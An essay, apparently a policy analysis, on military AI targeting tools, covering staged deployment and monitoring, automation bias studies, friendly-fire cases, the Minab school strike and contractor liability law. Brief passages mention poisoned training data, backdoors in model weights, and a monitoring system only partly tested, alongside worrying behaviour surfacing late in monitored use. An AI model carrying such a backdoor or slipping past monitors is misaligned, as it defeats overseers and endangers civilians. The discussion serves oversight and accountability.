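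Developers can look for problems that tests miss by deploying a model in stages and monitoring real use while the stakes are still low. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues for relying more on both. Anthropic had added a 24-hour review before allowing wider internal use of Mythos Preview as an agent, yet the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, in monitored use. Monitoring systems also need testing. In a correction to its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), Anthropic clarified that its adversarial tests had covered only one key component of its monitoring system.

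In military use, monitoring works best for errors that someone can still reverse. If a model ranks reports badly but analysts read every report anyway, they can still find what it ranked too low, and a monitor that detects the error can prevent another. An alert that arrives after a strike is too late to protect the people it hit.

| Check | Who can do it | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the training data for planted documents | The developer, unless it shares the data | Documents that look harmless |
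| Examining the model's internals | The developer, or a government with the weights and permission | Behaviour that researchers cannot yet recognise |
| Attacking the model with unclassified material | The developer, or outside testers with its consent | How the model handles real reports |
| Replaying old military reports | The government, or testers it has cleared | Tactics the enemy has not used yet |
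| Exercises with real operators | The government | The pressure and confusion of combat |
| Monitoring a sealed copy in use | The government or its host | Harm that happens before anyone reads the alert |

The developer and the government therefore each have to do some checks that the other cannot. An army that does only its own checks could still install a poisoned model. If it relied only on the developer's checks, it would not know how the model handles the army's own reports.

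### Is opacity a reason to trust none of them?

A sceptic could conclude that large models should play no part in decisions about using force. Nobody can tell from a model's weights what it will do, and no test can cover every situation, so any confidence in the model is partly a guess.

The usual reply is that armies already rely on people and software they do not fully understand. Nobody can look inside an analyst's brain to check how it reached a judgement. People behave better during inspections, accept bribes and give false reasons for their decisions. Large conventional programs contain faults that their engineers have never found. A model also has one advantage over an analyst, because testers can give it 30,000 cases in a day, more than any analyst could get through.

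This reply refutes the claim that opacity alone should rule out every use, but the comparison between analysts and models has limits. Different analysts tend to make different mistakes, and a colleague may notice them. If one model serves every unit, a single blind spot can distort every list at once. An opponent who obtains a copy of the model can practise on it for months, but cannot do that with an analyst. Engineers can usually trace a fault in conventional software to particular lines and check the repair, whereas retraining a model may fix one fault and introduce another.

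Opacity is therefore a good reason to limit how much depends on a model. It rules out connecting the ranking tool directly to a launcher, because one undetected fault could kill people before anyone intervened. But it is a weak reason to stop analysts from using the tool to decide which reports to read first, if they read them all.

Supporters of comparing AI models with people rarely mention that an army extends a new officer's responsibilities over years, under supervision, and withdraws them after serious errors. Passing an entrance exam does not earn an officer full authority. Hegseth's 30-day deadline gives a new model far less time than an officer gets.

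## Do military operators rely on AI advice too much or too little?

Many safeguards on military AI assume that a person will catch the machine's mistakes. Directive 3000.09 calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", and MIL-STD-882E lets a programme do less engineering analysis when a person has to complete each command. But people can accept a machine's advice when it is wrong or reject it when it is right.

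Military operators can do either: automation bias leads them to accept too much AI advice, and algorithm aversion leads them to reject too much. With automation bias, an analyst may make an error of commission, such as nominating a warehouse as a target just because a ranking tool put it third, or an error of omission, such as overlooking a launcher because the tool left it off the list. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when there is evidence that it is more reliable than one's own judgement. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and trusted their own mistaken judgement instead.

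Simply telling operators to be more sceptical or more trusting therefore does little good. The aim is for them to rely on a system as much as its real accuracy in the specific task justifies.

### What a reviewer adds to a 90%-accurate list

Suppose the ranking tool in the invented example recommends 1,000 sites, of which 900 are launcher sites. The table compares three analysts who each review every recommendation. The first approves 98% of both the correct and the incorrect ones.

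| Analyst | Wrong sites rejected (of 100) | Right sites rejected (of 900) | Sites approved | Share of approved sites that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried | 2 | 18 | 980 | 10% |
| Careful | 80 | 45 | 875 | 2.3% |
| Distrustful | 95 | 405 | 500 | 1% |

The hurried analyst's review does not change the error rate. The army could get the same result by deleting 20 sites at random, but after the review it would record all 1,000 as checked by a person.

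The distrustful analyst produces the list with the fewest false targets but discards 405 real launchers, some of which may later fire. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the task. For a strike in a town, missing a launcher may be better than hitting a clinic. In missile defence, operators who reject a correct warning can die as a result.

An analyst who is right only 70% of the time without the tool would make the results worse by overruling it whenever the two disagree. The analyst helps by overruling the tool only when there is a specific reason to, such as knowing that an informant has lied before.

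Errors can be harder to catch when a tool is more accurate. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation bias errors when their aid was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If a tool were right about 99 sites in a hundred, an analyst might stop looking for the one it got wrong.

### Experiments with the public and with cadets

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested roughly 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, they played ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds to decide.

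Participants first gave their own answer. In most rounds, they then received advice and could change their answer. The experimenters said the advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training. The advice was right or wrong at random.

People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance rose to 25% for people with a moderate background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a little knowledge making people overconfident.

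However, the advice was often right, so changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake. According to the appendix, among people who had done badly during practice, the share of changes that corrected an error rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their AI background increased. This suggests that knowledge of AI helps people judge when to follow its advice.

The sample is weak evidence of how trained operators would behave. The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, so most had little judgement of their own to weigh against the advice, and much less than an experienced analyst has.

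Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 of the original participants who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to check the AI's advice, cadets followed wrong advice an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for these members of the public, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores.

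Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, but it made little difference whether the adviser was a person or an algorithm. This is roughly how an army would want its officers to behave.

The paper also reports that the two groups rejected correct AI advice about equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of rounds, and concludes that aversion was much more common than automation bias. The counts do not seem to support this. The paper says it included only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets played five easy rounds each and received AI advice in 44% of them, or about 520 rounds, which is close to the paper's total of 516. The total therefore appears to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet, where keeping the first answer was not a rejection of the advice.

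The finding on automation bias is more reliable. Cadets were more accurate during practice, so wrong advice should have contradicted their answers more often and given them more chances to switch to it. Training may explain why they resisted, but the experiment cannot establish this because the cadets were volunteers and took part three years after the public sample, when AI tools were far more familiar.

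Neither experiment measured errors of omission, tested serving operators or used a language model. A language model's fluent explanation of each recommendation may persuade people more than a bare label does, so the results may not apply to tools like the one in the invented example.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is the US Army's main defence against missiles and aircraft. During the invasion of Iraq, its computer classified objects from radar data, and its crews could fire on them by following a largely automatic procedure. Patriot missiles shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

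On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's crew saw the symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. The battery's electronic query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, got no reply, most likely because the Tornado's equipment had lost power. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they fired on the Tornado.

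The operators' communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and had no wide picture of the airspace. They also lacked the codes for a second kind of query.

The British inquiry found that the computer's criteria were too broad, because the programmers had based them on anti-radiation missiles from around the world rather than on the threat from Iraq. The Army had trained crews to react quickly and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

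Theodore Postol, an MIT physicist and longtime critic of Patriot, doubted that anyone could reconstruct the event so precisely. In The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004), he inferred from the British report that the battery's data recorder had not been running, which would leave no reliable record of what the crew saw. He also asked how software could mistake a subsonic aircraft for a missile travelling at twice the speed of sound.

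On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, after the system classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. Operators elsewhere had seen similar faults. Robert Riggs, a reporter who travelled with Patriot batteries, told CBS News that screens showed missiles that did not exist and labelled friendly American aircraft as incoming missiles.

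The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine enemy missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, none of which did any damage. They also shot down two friendly aircraft over a period of about 41,000 friendly sorties. That is about 1 in 20,000, which sounds better than the 1 in 10,000 in the ranking tool's contract. But enemy missiles were so rare that the two mistakes made up 18% of the 11 American engagements. A crew deciding whether to believe an alarm needed to know something like the 18% figure.

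US Central Command found that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had followed its procedures and had not been negligent, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Excessive trust in the system was built into those procedures. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study by an Army Research Laboratory psychologist, calls the crews' behaviour automation bias but traces it to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier.

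Hawley recommended rethinking what the machine and the crew each do, so that soldiers really make the firing decisions, and developing more expert crews. The Defense Science Board also wanted more operator control, supported by new software, displays and training. It urged the Pentagon to repair the friend-or-foe system, which had already performed poorly in many exercises, and to share more data between air defence units. Even a sceptical crew would have had little evidence to judge by, with only a symbol on a screen and no reply from the aircraft.

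### Lavender in Gaza

The best-known claim about hurried review concerns Lavender, a system that the Israeli military used in Gaza. In April 2024 the magazine +972 reported, citing six unnamed intelligence officers, that Lavender marked people as suspected fighters and was wrong in about 10% of cases. Officers reportedly often spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. If that is accurate, their review added little.

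The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, relying on a Washington Post report from December 2024, think the claim that people had only seconds to decide was probably incorrect. In their view, Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept.

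Neither version has records that outsiders can check, so the review times remain unproven. The remedy depends on the cause. Better training could help officers who trust a machine too much, but it would not help if their commanders had decided that one error in ten was acceptable.

### The school in Minab

Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports that in the 2026 war with Iran, Claude ranked Maven's targets by strategic importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes. It cites the Washington Post's figure of more than 1,000 targets hit in the first 24 hours. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, said people kept final authority over what to attack and when. These accounts do not give the time people spent checking each target.

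On the first day, 28 February, a Tomahawk missile hit an elementary school in Minab and killed at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether AI had identified the school as a target and whether a person had verified it.

The available evidence points to an outdated record as a cause of the Minab school strike. The school stood on land that once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard compound. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* relays a September Bloomberg report on a Pentagon inquiry that the Pentagon had not released. An analyst had reportedly noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Officials also described compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems as contributing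 factors. This evidence does not establish that an AI system chose the school or contributed to the mistake.

Some former officials go further and say the software was not to blame. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports their view that the compound was probably on a target list people had compiled over decades, and that human reviewers would have looked at it again in the day or two before the strike. He argues that AI could have prevented the disaster by examining satellite images more closely or running a simple internet search. If so, the military relied on AI too little. This is plausible because the school had its own website, but nobody has shown that the tools in use would have found the site or that anyone would have acted on a warning.

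A human reviewer who checks a target against the same outdated database used to select it will confirm the error, even with an hour to do the review. The check has to use an independent source, such as a recent photograph.

### What developers and integrators can build in

Kahn and colleagues summarise a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make users think critically about the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or take a lot of mental effort to follow can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI. The ranking tool's single sentence of reasoning might therefore do more harm than good if analysts read it instead of the reports.

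Links to the source evidence are a better use of the screen. The integrator could show the informant's note beside each site, with the date of the latest photograph and a warning when the record is old. The Minab case suggests this would be valuable, though an analyst would still have to open the link.

An integrator can also display the tool's uncertainty. In the West Point experiment, cadets followed the adviser labelled "extensively tested" more often, which shows that such labels influence people. But the experimenters had attached that label to both right and wrong advice. A misleading label would steer careful officers towards bad advice, so testers should check the labels as well as the ranking. About nine in ten of the sites that the tool marked as 90% certain should turn out to be launchers.

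The army could also make analysts record their own judgement before they see the tool's. Everyone in both aircraft experiments had to do this, so there was no comparison group to show whether it helps. Requiring it for every site would also defeat the purpose of a tool meant to save people from reading several hundred reports. Requiring it for a random tenth of the sites would at least show how often analysts and the tool disagree.

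Software can also block approval until an analyst has opened the evidence or a minimum time has passed. A delay would probably have saved the Tornado, but it could have killed the Patriot crew if the target had been a real missile. Enforced delays therefore suit planned strikes on buildings much better than self-defence.

### What commanders must supply

Operators cannot match their trust to a system's accuracy if nobody tells them where it fails. Tests before 2003 had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but Hawley found that this information did not reach crew training or operating procedures. Training consisted largely of routine drills, which crews could perform well without learning to question the screen. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had also spent 12 years concentrating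 on ballistic missiles and had lost some of the skills needed to track aircraft.

The Defense Science Board, quoted by Hawley, recommended training on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". Planting known errors in the ranking tool's list would provide such surprises. The army should count both the wrong recommendations that analysts approve and the correct ones they reject. Otherwise, analysts could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

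A new analyst may lack the knowledge to spot a bad recommendation and the standing to object to it. The Patriot branch tended to put inexperienced people in key positions, and the Army's investigators asked for a review of how much expertise such a lethal system requires.

The commander also controls the pace. If a real check takes ten minutes, a staff of 20 can make 120 checks an hour. At the 1,000 recommendations an hour claimed for Maven, their commander would have to leave the other 880 unapproved or approve them without a real check.

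## Who answers when a decision made with AI goes wrong?

Suppose the analyst in the invented example nominates the warehouse a minute after reading the ranking tool's sentence of reasoning. The commander approves a strike, which kills nine people. The crates the informant saw turn out to hold medical supplies. If the army, the integrator and the developer are all American, each may have to answer for the deaths, but to different institutions and on different evidence.

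| Party | Who can bring a case | What they must prove |
|---|---|---|
| The state | Another state, if an international court has jurisdiction | The state's forces carried out the strike, and it broke a rule of international law |
| The commander, for the order | A military or international prosecutor | The commander gave the order with the state of mind the crime requires, usually intent to attack civilians |
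| The commander, for subordinates | A military or international prosecutor | A subordinate under the commander's effective control committed a crime; the commander knew or should have known, and failed to prevent or punish it |
| The operator | A military prosecutor | The operator had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and failed to perform it, on purpose or through neglect |
| The integrator or developer, under contract | The other party to the contract | The company broke a term of the contract, and this caused a loss |
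| The integrator or developer, in tort | The injured people or their families | The company owed them a duty of care and was careless, or sold a defective product, and this caused the harm |

### The state

Under the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, a state answers for what its armed forces do, so it answers for an attack whether a person or a program first identified the target. Proving a breach is harder than attributing the attack to the state, because an attack that kills civilians by mistake is not always unlawful. The law of war requires attackers to take all feasible precautions, so a state claiming a breach would have to show that the attacker skipped one, such as looking at a recent photograph of the target.

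The strike on the school in Minab has produced evidence of this kind. The New Indian Express reports that satellite images had for years shown a playground at the site and walls separating it from the military compound. Human Rights Watch (2026) argued that the United States appeared not to have taken all feasible precautions and should investigate the attack as a war crime. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that in September a UN-backed fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal court would apply. The mission's report is not binding, but prosecutors could use it later.

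Nobody can easily force a state to accept such a finding. The International Court of Justice hears a case only if both states have consented to its jurisdiction. A White House spokeswoman dismissed the mission's report, saying that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. In March, the UN's human rights chief had said that those who carried out the attack were responsible for investigating it, according to Channels TV's *UN Demands ‘Justice’ After Iran School Strike* (2026). In practice, the attacker usually runs the first inquiry into a wrongful strike.

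### The commander and the analyst

Under the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, the criminal-law doctrine of "command responsibility" applies only when subordinates have committed a crime, not whenever something goes wrong. The analyst in the example made an honest mistake, and the tool cannot commit a crime, so there was no crime for the commander to prevent or punish. The United States has not joined the treaty, though its own military law also holds commanders responsible for some crimes by their troops.

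A prosecutor could instead charge the commander over the order itself, but intent would be difficult to prove. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as sufficient for the crime of attacking civilians, whereas the Rome Statute generally requires intent and knowledge. Under the tribunal's approach, the test reports could decide the case. A commander who had read that the tool put clinics in the top ten once in every hundred trials, and still struck from the top of the list within minutes, would struggle to call the strike an honest mistake. A commander who had never seen the reports would have a better defence, which gives commanders an incentive not to read them. The army can remove that incentive by making commanders sign for the results before they use the tool.

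The analyst could face a charge of dereliction of duty under US military law. The charge might succeed if orders required analysts to open every report and this analyst had not. It would probably fail if the command had set a pace of 72 seconds per recommendation, because the analyst could not have read the reports in that time. US Central Command similarly cleared the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado because the crew had followed its procedures.

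Armies can also reprimand people or remove them from their posts, which takes less proof than a conviction. This is the most likely way for anyone in the example to face consequences.

### What the army can claim from its suppliers

The contract in the invented example promised that the tool would put a protected site in the top ten in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases, so one wrong recommendation would not prove a breach. The army would have to show that the error rate in use was higher, or that somebody had changed the configuration without permission. Standard federal supply contracts also make the government's acceptance of a product final, except for fraud and hidden defects that a reasonable inspection would miss. A backdoor could count as a hidden defect, but a weakness that the army's test office could have found with ordinary cases probably would not.

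Minab raises a simpler contractual question about whose job it was to notice old data. Officials told Bloomberg that some US Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, according to Zee News. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the data or for spotting gaps in it, and that nothing showed its software had failed. Both accounts could be true, because staff can rely on a function that nobody ordered. Palantir has since added a tool that rechecks the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with it said it had already found some anomalies. That suggests such a check was technically possible before the strike, but not that the contract required one.

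Contract claims do little for the families. They have no contract with either company, and any money goes to the army or the integrator.

### Boyle and the duty to warn

The families could try a tort claim, a civil action for compensation that doesn't depend on a contract. American suppliers rarely lose such cases over military equipment, mainly because of a defence the U.S. Supreme Court recognised in Boyle v. United Technologies (1988). David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot, survived a crash off Virginia in 1983 but drowned because he could not get out. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the water pressure, and a jury awarded him $725,000. The court of appeals overturned the award.

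The Supreme Court agreed, by five votes to four, that federal law can override state tort law in such cases. (It sent the case back because it could not tell whether the lower court had weighed evidence that belonged to a jury.) Its reasoning was that Congress had shielded the government from lawsuits over policy choices, and choosing a helicopter's design is one. Suits against the manufacturer would undermine that protection, since manufacturers would pass the cost on. A supplier escapes liability for a design defect if it meets three conditions:

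1. The United States approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to those specifications.
3. The supplier warned the United States about dangers in using the equipment that the supplier knew about and the government did not.

The Court added the duty to warn because manufacturers could otherwise avoid liability by hiding a danger, when reporting it might lose them the contract. Justice William Brennan, dissenting, objected that the approval could be "a rubber stamp" from an official who never noticed the defect, and that a supplier that also missed the defect would be immune, however obvious it was.

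A developer would struggle to meet the first condition for a general-purpose language model. No official approves a specification for billions of weights, and the adjectives in NSPM-11 are not precise. A ready-made language model is much like the stock helicopters in the Court's example, which a procurement officer orders by model number. The government has no significant interest in which way their hatches open, so the manufacturer gets no special protection. Even the 1 in 10,000 limit may not help, because it sets a result and leaves the method to the supplier. In the Court's example of that situation, the government specifies only an air conditioner's cooling capacity, and state law could still require the manufacturer to add a safety feature.

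The integrator has a stronger defence if the army approved the exact wording of the standing instructions. If the army had insisted on ranking "any covered vehicle that could carry" a launcher and a lorry driver died as a result, a suit over that wording would challenge the army's own choice. The defence may also depend on how the army bought the model. Boyle concerned goods, and *Tort Suits Against Federal Contractors* notes that some lower courts later extended the defence to services. A sealed copy of the model looks more like goods, and a model the developer runs in its own cloud looks more like a service.

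The duty to warn matters for AI because testing reveals dangers that the supplier then has to report. Suppose a supplier's own tests show that its model treats any mention of crates at night as a sign of weapons. The supplier had nothing specific to report before the test, but now it has to tell the government or lose the defence. A general notice that "the model can make mistakes" would probably not be enough, because the government already knows that. A useful warning would describe the error, the conditions that produce it and how often it occurs. The government needs no warning if the army's own testers have already found the same fault.

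A rule that covers only known dangers gives suppliers a reason to learn less. The law and economics scholars Polinsky and Shavell (2010) describe this effect for disclosure duties in general: a firm that must publish what it finds may do less research and testing. If the effect is strong enough, the duty fails because firms have little to disclose. The army can counter this by specifying the tests in the contract and requiring the developer to hand over all the results.

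### The airliner and the Aegis system

Families have already tried to sue over a mistaken attack involving a computerised combat system. On 3 July 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board, after its crew mistook the Airbus for an Iranian F-14 fighter. In *Koohi v. United States*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 1992, relatives of some of the dead sued the United States for operating the ship negligently and several companies for design defects in Aegis, the ship's computerised air defence system.

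The court, which hears federal appeals from the western states, ruled that judges could hear such a case because awarding damages would not require them to direct military operations. It then dismissed the claims against the government under an exception for "combatant activities" in wartime. The court added that the exception applies whether the military's missiles "turn out to be 'smart' or dumb". It gave three reasons for the exception: Congress did not want troops to worry about lawsuits in combat, war creates too many innocent victims to single out a few for compensation, and few Americans would want to punish their own troops for such mistakes.

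The court extended the exception to the makers of Aegis. It reasoned that in wartime nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to the people against whom the military directs authorised force, so a court could not create one by making the manufacturers pay. The case ended before trial, so no jury examined whether Aegis had a design defect. A trial might also have used the ship's data to test Kahn and colleagues' account that Aegis was right and the crew overrode it.

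The outcome left the families with no court that would decide who was at fault. According to a concurring judge, the United States paid the passengers' estates but deliberately acknowledged no wrongdoing.

### What Hencely v. Fluor changes

On 22 April 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court narrowed suppliers' protection from lawsuits in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp*. Fluor, a contractor at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, was responsible for supervising a worker who was secretly a Taliban operative. In 2016 he built a bomb on the base, partly with tools he did not need for his job, and killed five people. Winston Hencely, a soldier who confronted him, suffered a fractured skull and brain injuries. The Army found that Fluor's "complacency" and poor supervision were the main contributing factor. Lower courts still dismissed Hencely's suit, reasoning that contractors working under military command in combat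 activities are immune from all claims during wartime.

The Supreme Court rejected that theory by six votes to three. It held that Boyle protects a contractor only when the government directed the act that led to the suit. Fluor had allegedly ignored the military's instructions, so Hencely could sue, but he still has to prove his case in the lower court.

Working in a war zone is no longer a defence in itself for AI suppliers. If the integrator had rewritten the ranking tool's instructions without the army's permission, and American soldiers had died because the tool then directed a strike at their position, their families would have a case much like Hencely's. The integrator would have a stronger defence if the army had ordered the change.

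The families of the people in the warehouse face a harder task. In *Hencely*, the Supreme Court did not mention *Koohi* or decide whether a supplier owes any duty of care to people whom the military attacks on purpose after mistaking who they are. A court could still dismiss the families' claim on the ground that the supplier owes them none. But the Supreme Court also held that a suit conflicts with federal interests only if the challenged action can reasonably count as the military's own. The families' lawyers would therefore have to separate the army's decision to fire at the warehouse from the fault in the weights, which the army did not choose, although both contributed to the same deaths.

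Secrecy could still end the case, because the government can refuse to release secret evidence and courts sometimes dismiss a suit that cannot go ahead without it. Justice Samuel Alito warned in his *Hencely* dissent that lawsuits against contractors could expose sensitive documents and put commanders under cross-examination, because contractors will defend themselves by blaming the military. An integrator in a targeting case would almost certainly do this, and it would need the army's logs to support its claim.

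### Does a machine leave nobody to blame?

Philosophers have asked whether anyone deserves blame when a machine does something its makers could not predict. Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He starts from the common view that people are responsible for a machine only if they understand how it will behave and can control it. Machines that learn from experience can behave in ways that neither the manufacturer nor the user could foresee. Matthias concludes that it would be unfair to blame either of them, and that society must either give up such machines or accept the gap.

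Robert Sparrow applied the idea to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers did not intend this and could not predict it, the commander did not choose the target, and punishing the aircraft would be meaningless. Sparrow believes that a just war requires somebody to be responsible for each death, so he concludes that using such weapons is wrong.

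Both arguments apply less well to the ranking tool, because its sealed model does not learn during use and a person approves each target. Sparrow also accepts that if a manufacturer warns buyers that a weapon may attack the wrong target, responsibility passes to those who deploy it. This resembles Boyle's duty to warn. Sparrow thinks blaming the commander becomes less fair as the weapon gains autonomy. That seems too generous to commanders, since people who let a dangerous dog loose in a playground are to blame even if they cannot predict which child it will bite.

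Madeleine Elish worries about the opposite error, in which one person gets too much blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the human operator to the part of a car that collapses in a crash. That part protects the driver, but an operator who becomes a "moral crumple zone" protects the technology and its makers by taking the blame for them. Her cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447, in which operators took much of the blame although automated systems had limited what they could see or do. The analyst risks becoming a moral crumple zone too, because the army's records would show the analyst's name beside the approval but might not include the pace the commander set or the fact that a photograph was missing.

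In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven propose two conditions for blame to be fair. "Tracking" requires the whole system, including its people, to respond to the relevant moral reasons and facts. "Tracing" requires that at least one person involved in the design or use understands what the system can do and accepts moral responsibility for its effects. Testers can partly check tracking by adding a report that the crates hold medicine and seeing whether the warehouse drops off the list. Tracing would fail if the analyst had never learned how often the tool is wrong and no senior officer had taken responsibility for it. Clicking "approve" therefore doesn't prove that a person had meaningful control, and an official far from the strike may have had more.

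Critics of the responsibility gap reply that in most real cases responsibility is spread among many people rather than missing. The officials who described the Minab inquiry seem to support this view. They blamed an accumulation of smaller decisions rather than a single catastrophic one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Leaders had shortened the time for finalising targets and cut the staff who protect civilians, and Zee News adds that nobody from the civilian harm teams reviewed the site. People made each of these choices, and none depended on an unpredictable machine.

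The critics are right about decision-support systems, at least morally. But the law still has trouble when responsibility is divided among several parties, because each test in the table above applies to one party at a time. In the warehouse case, the analyst followed orders, the commander trusted a tested tool, the integrator met its contract and the developer disclosed what it knew. Nine people can die without any individual or company meeting the legal test. An army can make this less likely by naming an official who signs, before the tool is used, that it is fit for targeting and who answers if it was not.

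### Evidence, and who gets to see it

To find out why the warehouse was third on the list, an investigator needs the usage logs, the standing instructions, the filters and the exact version of the model. The investigator also needs a record of what the analyst's screen displayed and which reports the analyst opened. The army should make a protected copy of all this on the day of the incident, before routine updates replace it. Palantir has since added to Maven, so investigators who ran the Minab data through the present version would learn little about what staff saw in February.

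Such records might resolve the dispute over AI's role at Minab. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites Bloomberg as reporting that Maven recommended the school site. A person could still have approved it, as the retired general David Petraeus believes. The logs would probably show both steps, but they also contain targets and intelligence sources, so the public is unlikely to see them. A reviewer outside the chain of command who has a security clearance could examine the logs and publish the sequence of events without the secrets.

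Incident reports help other users of the same model only if they are shared outside the unit. Even under the reporting programme that a House subcommittee proposed in May, a classified report might reach only the few people cleared for that operation. The Pentagon could reduce this problem by circulating a short version that gives the model's version number, the type of error and the conditions in which it occurred. Somebody also has to act on the report. The 2019 note about changes at Minab, for example, apparently never reached the main targeting database.

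Military investigations also have limits, as an inquiry unrelated to AI shows. After an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at a port in Kuwait on 1 March, the Army investigated the facts and circumstances of the attack, not possible wrongdoing, and recommended no discipline, according to The Times of Israel's *US Army probe finds Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait*. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* describes the report as nearly 400 pages long, heavily redacted and not public. A wounded officer complained to Congress and asked for an outside investigation. Witnesses may speak more freely in a fact-finding inquiry because nobody is looking for a culprit, but another body then has to decide who should answer.

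The Minab inquiry has not publicly reached that stage. It began in March, and officials told the Los Angeles Times in September that it had been nearly complete for several months. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a CNN report that the Pentagon also delayed a separate review of the intelligence. The findings were still unpublished in late October.

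The Pentagon's inspector general, who audits and investigates the department, is more independent of commanders. The office can obtain classified records, but the defence secretary can legally stop an investigation to protect national security, provided Congress receives the reasons. Members of Congress can question officials, withhold money and demand documents. In July, lawmakers called on the Pentagon to release the Minab findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Even when a committee gets a secret report, its members generally cannot tell voters what is in it. The new majorities that take over in January could issue subpoenas, which would help most if the logs from February still exist.

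### Should developers pay?

The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) lists several options for Congress after *Hencely*. Congress could leave the courts to develop the law, restore broad protection for contractors in combat, limit protection to contractors following specific government commands, or remove the protection based on combat activities altogether.

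Broad protection would keep suppliers willing to sell to the military, but it would also protect an integrator that broke the army's instructions. Protecting suppliers only when they follow specific commands works well for integrators. It works less well for developers, because the army gives them few commands about how to train a general-purpose model, so a developer could be liable for a use it never saw and could not have prevented. Making developers pay for every wrongful strike would encourage careful training, but it would also make them liable for failures they cannot prevent, such as an analyst not opening a report, and the cost might drive smaller companies out.

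Holding a developer liable for hiding a known danger is easier to justify, because the developer controls what it discloses. The rule would work even on a network where the developer cannot see how the army uses its model. A court would need proof that the developer had the test result and withheld it, which would depend on the developer having kept good records.

The Pentagon can already offer suppliers indemnity, a promise to cover their losses, for unusually hazardous work. This protects a small developer from a ruinous judgment and makes it more likely that a successful claimant gets paid. But a supplier that never bears a loss has less reason to be careful, and an indemnity pays nothing to families whose claims the courts dismiss. Congress could give suppliers a reason to be careful by denying them indemnity for any danger they knew about and did not report. To help the families, it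 would need a separate compensation fund that pays without requiring them to identify which line of code or which officer was at fault.
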